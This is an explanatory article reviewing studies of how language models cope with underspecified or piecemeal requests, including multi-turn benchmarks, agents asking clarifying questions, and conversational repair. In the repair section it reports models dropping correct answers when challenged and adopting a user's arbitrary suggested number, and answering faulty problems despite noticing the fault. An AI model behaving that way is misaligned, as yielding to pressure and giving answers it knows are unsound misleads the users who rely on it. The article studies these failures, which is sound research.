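Wu and colleagues took replies of this kind from four models and asked the models about the underlying fact on its own, without the plan or the numbers. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. The researchers conclude that the original request suppresses knowledge the models have. They didn't repeat the test on replies that went straight to the calculation, so the evidence supports this conclusion only for replies that had already mentioned the problem, where one would most expect the models to know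 the fact.

These results seem to weaken the sceptics' argument, at least in its strict form. A system that had learned nothing about the world from text could not explain why a car has to be at a car wash, or get 95% of the CORE-100 questions right once the missing fact was in the prompt. But sceptics can answer that understanding a request means thinking of the relevant fact without being given it, which several models often fail to do. These models also fail where sceptics would expect, on errands where a familiar rule gives the wrong answer.

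Newer models have improved unevenly. Claude Opus 4.5 never chose "drive" in Wunderlich's test, but its successor, Opus 4.6, always did. GPT-5 chose it in seven runs out of ten, while the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never did. None of these studies tested OpenAI or Anthropic models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in April 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. Asking a current model the original question would reveal little because, as Danilevsky told IBM, models have since learned the answer from the internet. Less famous versions, such as the one about the tyres, are a better test.

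### People's own lapses

People also fail to use what they know. When researchers ask, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer two, although many of them know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. In the original experiments, which Erickson and Mattson published in 1981, people who knew the relevant facts answered 52.3% of questions like this as if nothing were wrong.

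Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested whether people answer questions that contain false details just to be polite to the experimenter. They gave 98 students 40 questions, half of which contained a false detail. The students knew that some questions might be unanswerable, and "can't say" was always among the options. For almost half of the faulty questions, the students still chose the answer that would have been right if the detail had been correct. In later experiments, money for correct answers reduced this error only slightly.

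The students chose "can't say" for 39% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones. Scored in the same way as the models, that is a selectivity of 0.28, lower than any model's on CORE-100. The tasks are very different, and some students won't have known the facts, but the comparison shows how badly people can do when a question looks familiar.

A leading explanation is that people compare a question with their memory only roughly and answer if enough of it matches. Moses fits because, like Noah, he is an Old Testament figure. When researchers used Nixon instead, the illusion disappeared. Something similar may happen when a model is asked whether to walk or drive a short distance to a car wash, since nearly everything in the question matches the many cases where walking is best. If so, one wrong answer about a car wash doesn't show that a model lacks understanding, just as answering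 "two" doesn't show that a person has never heard of Noah.

Language models have shown the Moses illusion too. One question in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) is who designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid, though the church is in Barcelona. A version of GPT-3 answered 72% of such questions as if they were sound, while later models were good at spotting the false detail. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT was more likely to report an error when a question contained a false detail, such as calling the cartoon dog Snoopy a cat, than when it contained none. But the questions in that study came from a 2001 experiment on people, so some of them may have been in ChatGPT's training text.

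## Do models recover when the missing details arrive?

A user who receives a menu for six and then mentions two more guests expects a menu for eight. If missing information is the only problem, the model should correct its reply whenever the details arrive, and an early guess should do little harm. The main test of this is Laban and Hayashi's piecemeal benchmark. ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, gave their paper an Outstanding Paper award, noting a gap between most training data and how people use the models.

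### A task in pieces

Laban and Hayashi took about 600 complete tasks from existing test sets, used a language model to split each task into pieces, and checked the pieces by hand. One task is a school maths problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first piece only asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later pieces supply the rate, the target and the melting, in any order. Jay makes a net gain of 12 snowballs an hour, so the answer is five hours. A model that answers before the piece about melting arrives will probably give three hours.

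GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces of the task and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. If the tested model asked about melting, for example, GPT-4o-mini would reveal that detail next. Nobody told the tested model that more details were coming. Software scored every complete answer, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out. Only the best answer counted, so a model had several chances in a conversation but only one when it got the complete task at once.

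The 15 models tried each task ten times in every condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows the average score out of 100 on each of the six kinds of task for GPT-4.1, one of the best models in the study.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
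| Issuing commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captioning a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Solving a maths problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

In the control condition, shown in the middle column, GPT-4.1 did nearly as well with all the pieces in one message as with the original wording, so splitting the tasks lost little information. The average drop of 39% across all models is relative to the original score. On database queries, for example, GPT-4.1 lost 47 of its 93 points, or about half. Two models that reason before they answer, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

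The problem doesn't affect every task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored no lower when they translated a document two sentences at a time, because new sentences left the earlier translation intact. The problem arises when a new detail changes the whole answer, as the melting does. For factual questions, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a smaller relative decline of 17% across ten models. Letting the models look up documents did not eliminate the decline.

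### Good runs and typical runs

A lower average could mean that models have become less able or only less dependable. To separate the two, Laban and Hayashi calculated two measures from the ten runs of each task:

aptitude = 90th percentile score

unreliability = 90th percentile score − 10th percentile score

Aptitude describes a model's best runs, and unreliability is the distance between its good runs and its bad ones. Suppose a model tries one task ten times in each condition:

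| | Scores | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete task | 95, 95, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 85, 85 | 90 | 95 | 10 |
| Piece by piece | 90, 90, 80, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 20, 20 | 60 | 90 | 70 |

The best runs are almost as good as before, but average performance has fallen by a third, and a user gets only one run and can't choose which.

The real results followed this pattern, with aptitude falling by 16% on average and unreliability rising by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points. Stronger models were more reliable than weak ones when given complete instructions, but about as unreliable when the instructions came piecemeal.

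Four of the six kinds of task are scored pass or fail, which exaggerates the contrast. A model that solves such a task in three runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100, the same as one that solves it in nine, so most of a decline in performance will show up as unreliability. Still, a model that succeeds in only some runs evidently can combine the details.

Some of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 on complete tasks, but only from 41 to about 30 in piecemeal conversations, even when the simulated user's temperature was also at its lowest. One different token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. In a test on 31 longer tasks, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with a single message to 49 with just two.

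### How an early guess survives

In one of the maths conversations, the user wants a total number of calories and reveals the task in six pieces. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, begins by describing four unrelated pastries. It interprets the user's later details correctly, but in the fourth turn it also updates its description of those pastries. By the end it no longer addresses the request for a total and gives only the calories in the mini blueberry muffins, which is half of the calculation. The correct total was 85,000.

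Each reply becomes part of the text from which the model generates the next one. If the model states a guess as a fact, nothing in that text distinguishes it from what the user said. In coding and maths, conversations where the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 where it waited until the final fifth. This is only a correlation, since harder tasks may also invite earlier answers. The answers also seem to keep material from earlier drafts, as correct programs were 27% longer when the instructions arrived piecemeal than when they were complete from the start.

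In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues edited finished conversations to test whether the model's earlier guesses caused its loss in score. They replaced all its earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its last answer again. If the guesses caused the whole loss, this should have restored the score. The average across 2,973 conversations rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, a much smaller gain than the average loss of about 0.19.

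That small average combines large gains and large losses. On pass-or-fail tasks, 51% of the failed conversations now succeeded, but 15% of the successful ones now failed. Scores for software commands rose by 0.223, while scores for code fell by 0.133, presumably because earlier drafts of a program also contain work worth keeping. Some failures would have become successes on any second try, but in a check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, deleting the old replies raised scores by about 0.36 more than generating the last answer again.

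Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements changed nothing. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) likewise found that leaving out a model's past replies restored part of its performance in maths.

Old guesses therefore explain some of the loss. Another part may arise because models have trouble collecting scattered details, a task that Liu and colleagues' mediator did for them. When models in Laban and Hayashi's study summarised documents that arrived over eight turns, 20% of their final citations were to documents from the last turn and 8% to documents from the second or third.

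A model's work can also get worse during a conversation without an early wrong guess. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight turns of changing requirements. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the programs lost behaviour that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

### A user who never objects

The simulated user in the benchmark never tells the model that it has guessed wrong. If the model answered that Jay needs three hours, a person might reply, "No, some of them melt." The simulated user only mentions that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out that its earlier answer no longer holds. This unusual passivity may account for part of the 39%.

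One variation of the experiment is relevant to the objection. After giving the last piece, the user told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, listed all the pieces again and asked for another attempt. Few real users give that much help. The table shows average scores on four of the six kinds of task.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| All earlier pieces repeated at every turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |
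| Correction and full list at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| All pieces in one fresh message | 90.9 | 84.4 |

The correction recovered about half of the loss, so the objection has some merit. But both models still scored far below what they achieved with the same pieces in a new conversation, even though the last message now contained everything they needed. The earlier turns are the most likely reason.

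In other ways the simulated user is easier to serve than a real one, because it always knows the goal and never changes its mind. Laban and Hayashi therefore think losses are larger in ordinary use. They did not test this with real users, so it is unclear whether people's corrections would reduce the losses more than their changes of mind would increase them.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" suggests that users whose conversation has gone wrong ask the model to collect everything they have said, then paste the result into a new conversation. This advice follows from the control, in which models did better when they received all the details in one message. Telling the model at the start that details would come in stages helped by only about 1%.

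### Newer models

In February 2026, Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. The biggest gains were in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. Laban still suspects that real losses are worse.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The Decoder describes a comparison between piecemeal conversations and a single prompt containing all the pieces, but Laban and Hayashi calculated the 39% loss against the original instructions. Against the single prompt, their 2025 models lost about 36%.

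Li and colleagues tested old and new models under the same conditions, so their comparison is cleaner. Grok 4.5 lost 15% less than GPT-4o, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 29% less. This is real progress, but the problem is far from solved. Neither test included a GPT-6 model.

### Agents that can ask

In these conversations, the details arrived whether or not the model asked for them. An agent that has to get the details itself must notice the gap, ask about it and use the answer. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested all three steps on 500 real reports of problems in Python software, each with tests that show whether a fix works. GPT-4o rewrote every report as a vague summary. The agent worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary plus answers from a simulated user who had the full report.

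The agents did not ask questions when they had no instruction to interact. With encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished full reports from summaries with 89% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 3.5 with 84%, while the other four models had difficulty. In the main test, the researchers required the agents to ask questions, which raised the number of problems fixed by up to 74% compared with the summary alone. Every model still did significantly worse than with the full report. The first column of figures in the table is calculated from the published results.

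| Model | Problems fixed with questions | Share of its own score with the full report |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Coder | 46% | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | About 80% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28% | About 80% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 7% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% |

The two Sonnet models are the most informative pair. Their figures imply that, given the full report, Sonnet 4 fixed about 73% of the problems and Sonnet 3.5 about 50%. When the models had to ask questions to get the details, Sonnet 4's lead shrank from 23 points to about 5, even though the researchers allowed it up to 100 steps and Sonnet 3.5 only 30.

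Agents don't always use the answers they get. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which file to change, received the answer and then searched the code for the file anyway. It fixed 40% of the problems when it had learned the location from the user and 48% when it hadn't. For Sonnet 3.5, the figures were 60% and 38%. The agents chose when to ask, so these differences may partly reflect which problems they asked about. The summaries were also vaguer than most incomplete reports that people write, which usually include some code or an error message.

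Some missing details do no harm, and a good agent shouldn't ask about those. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two details from long tasks in three existing test sets, ran agents on each altered task several times, and sorted the gaps by the results. A gap was outcome-critical if the agents always failed, divergent if the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably filled it. The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign gaps. The researchers chose these proportions, so the counts don't show how common each kind is in real requests.

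The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas tests how well models use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests how well they repair code.

| Model | Test set | Complete task | Details deleted | Details deleted, can ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | MCP-Atlas | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | MCP-Atlas | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
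| Gemini 3 Pro | MCP-Atlas | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MCP-Atlas | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | MCP-Atlas | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | SWE-Bench Pro | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-Bench Pro | 93 | 69 | 73 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | SWE-Bench Pro | 87 | 73 | 72 | 0 |

Three of the scores are exactly 100 because Pu and colleagues kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that those three models could solve. On that set, asking recovered 21 to 32 points, but no model got back to its original score. How often models asked depended heavily on the kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its attempts with software tools but only 11% of those at code, where it gained nothing. GPT-5.2 kept asking on the code tasks and gained 22 points. On the third set, which simulates office work, no model gained more than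 about 7 points.

The kind of missing detail mattered too. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 92% of the tasks that lacked background knowledge, such as the meaning of jargon, without asking anything, but only 37% of those that lacked a constraint, such as a threshold or a time limit. The first figure is rough because only about a dozen tasks lacked background, but the contrast fits the difference between details a model can infer and those only the user knows. Vague wording could be worse than leaving a detail out completely, which could make the gap easier to notice. When a task mentioned only "the file", agents often picked one confidently.

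Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved more when it asked more questions, but it gained less per question. It asked 266 questions when its instructions said the user was waiting to help, and 124 when they said the user was very busy. Its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. GPT-5.2 asked most often, and a language model that judged the questions found unnecessary ones in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked any. The most common fault across models was combining several questions into one.

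### Correcting a model in conversation

Linguists use "repair" to mean the ways speakers fix problems of hearing or understanding. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) studied repair in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, using 5,111 maths problems, about half of which had no answer. In one of the unanswerable problems, Faye puts −6 crayons in each row.

To start the repair, the model first had to point out that it couldn't answer. The five models solved 85% to 98% of the sound problems but declined to answer only 18% to 45% of the faulty ones. They often mentioned the fault and answered anyway. By a rough automatic count, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 70% of its wrong answers to faulty problems and GPT-4o in 60%.

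The researchers then challenged every answer in three ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the specific answer was correct, or suggested the arbitrary number 36. GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers to sound problems, but it also kept more than 70% of its wrong answers to both sound and faulty problems. A version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers much more often. It corrected about half of its wrong answers to faulty problems but abandoned between 31% and 43% of its correct answers to sound ones.

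Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its correct answers to sound problems but was easier to mislead on faulty ones. When the user suggested 36, it corrected only 13% of its wrong answers, far fewer than after the other two challenges, and it answered 36 in 1,127 cases. Accepting the user's number is easier to justify on a faulty problem than on a sound one, since the user might know a fact that the problem leaves out, but none of the three challenges supplied such a fact. "Are you sure?" prompts a model to reconsider without giving it new information, so a user who wants to correct a false assumption does better to state the missing detail.

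### What slow recovery says about the explanations

If models didn't understand requests at all, they should do badly even when one message contains every detail. They did well in that condition, so the strict sceptical view can't explain why they did so much worse when the same details arrived over several messages. A milder version could still be right, because a reader who understood Jay's problem would see at once that the melting makes "three hours" wrong, and models often fail to act on consequences like this.

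The idea that models guess what the average user wants explains both the first wrong guess and why agents can't fill the harmful gaps in the tests by Pu and colleagues. It doesn't explain why half of the loss remained after the simulated user listed every piece again.

Post-training is a more plausible cause of that remainder. A model trained mainly on single replies gets little practice at abandoning its own draft, and training on simulated conversations has improved results on longer tasks. But Laban and Hayashi didn't retrain any models, so their experiment can't confirm the cause. Rewarding models only for asking questions may not be enough, since Kamiński and colleagues found that much of the problem remained even when the questions were perfectly timed.

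The argument for letting models make assumptions depends on corrections being quick, so it is weakened most when corrections often fail. Suppose a correction takes two minutes but fails half the time, and the user then needs another ten minutes to start again. A wrong guess takes an average of seven minutes to fix, so a one-minute question is worth asking when the chance of a wrong guess is above 14%. If corrections always worked, that threshold would be 50%. The argument still holds for small tasks, where starting again takes seconds.

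### Better guesses or better work

The two Sonnet models suggest that stronger models mostly do better work once they know what the user wants, rather than making fewer wrong assumptions. The newer one was far better with a full report, but only slightly better at recognising an incomplete one and at fixing problems by asking questions. GPT-5.6 Luna and the models in Laban's retest had smaller losses, which suggests that recovery is also improving, though more slowly than performance on complete tasks.

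The two abilities are hard to separate in agents, because a capable agent can sometimes find a missing detail without asking. When Claude Sonnet 4 had only the summary of a problem, it explored the code at length and tried several solutions. Qwen 3 Coder filled in some missing details from its training, and some of those guesses were right. None of these studies counted wrong assumptions directly, so a higher score may mean that a model guessed better, checked its guess or dropped a bad one sooner.
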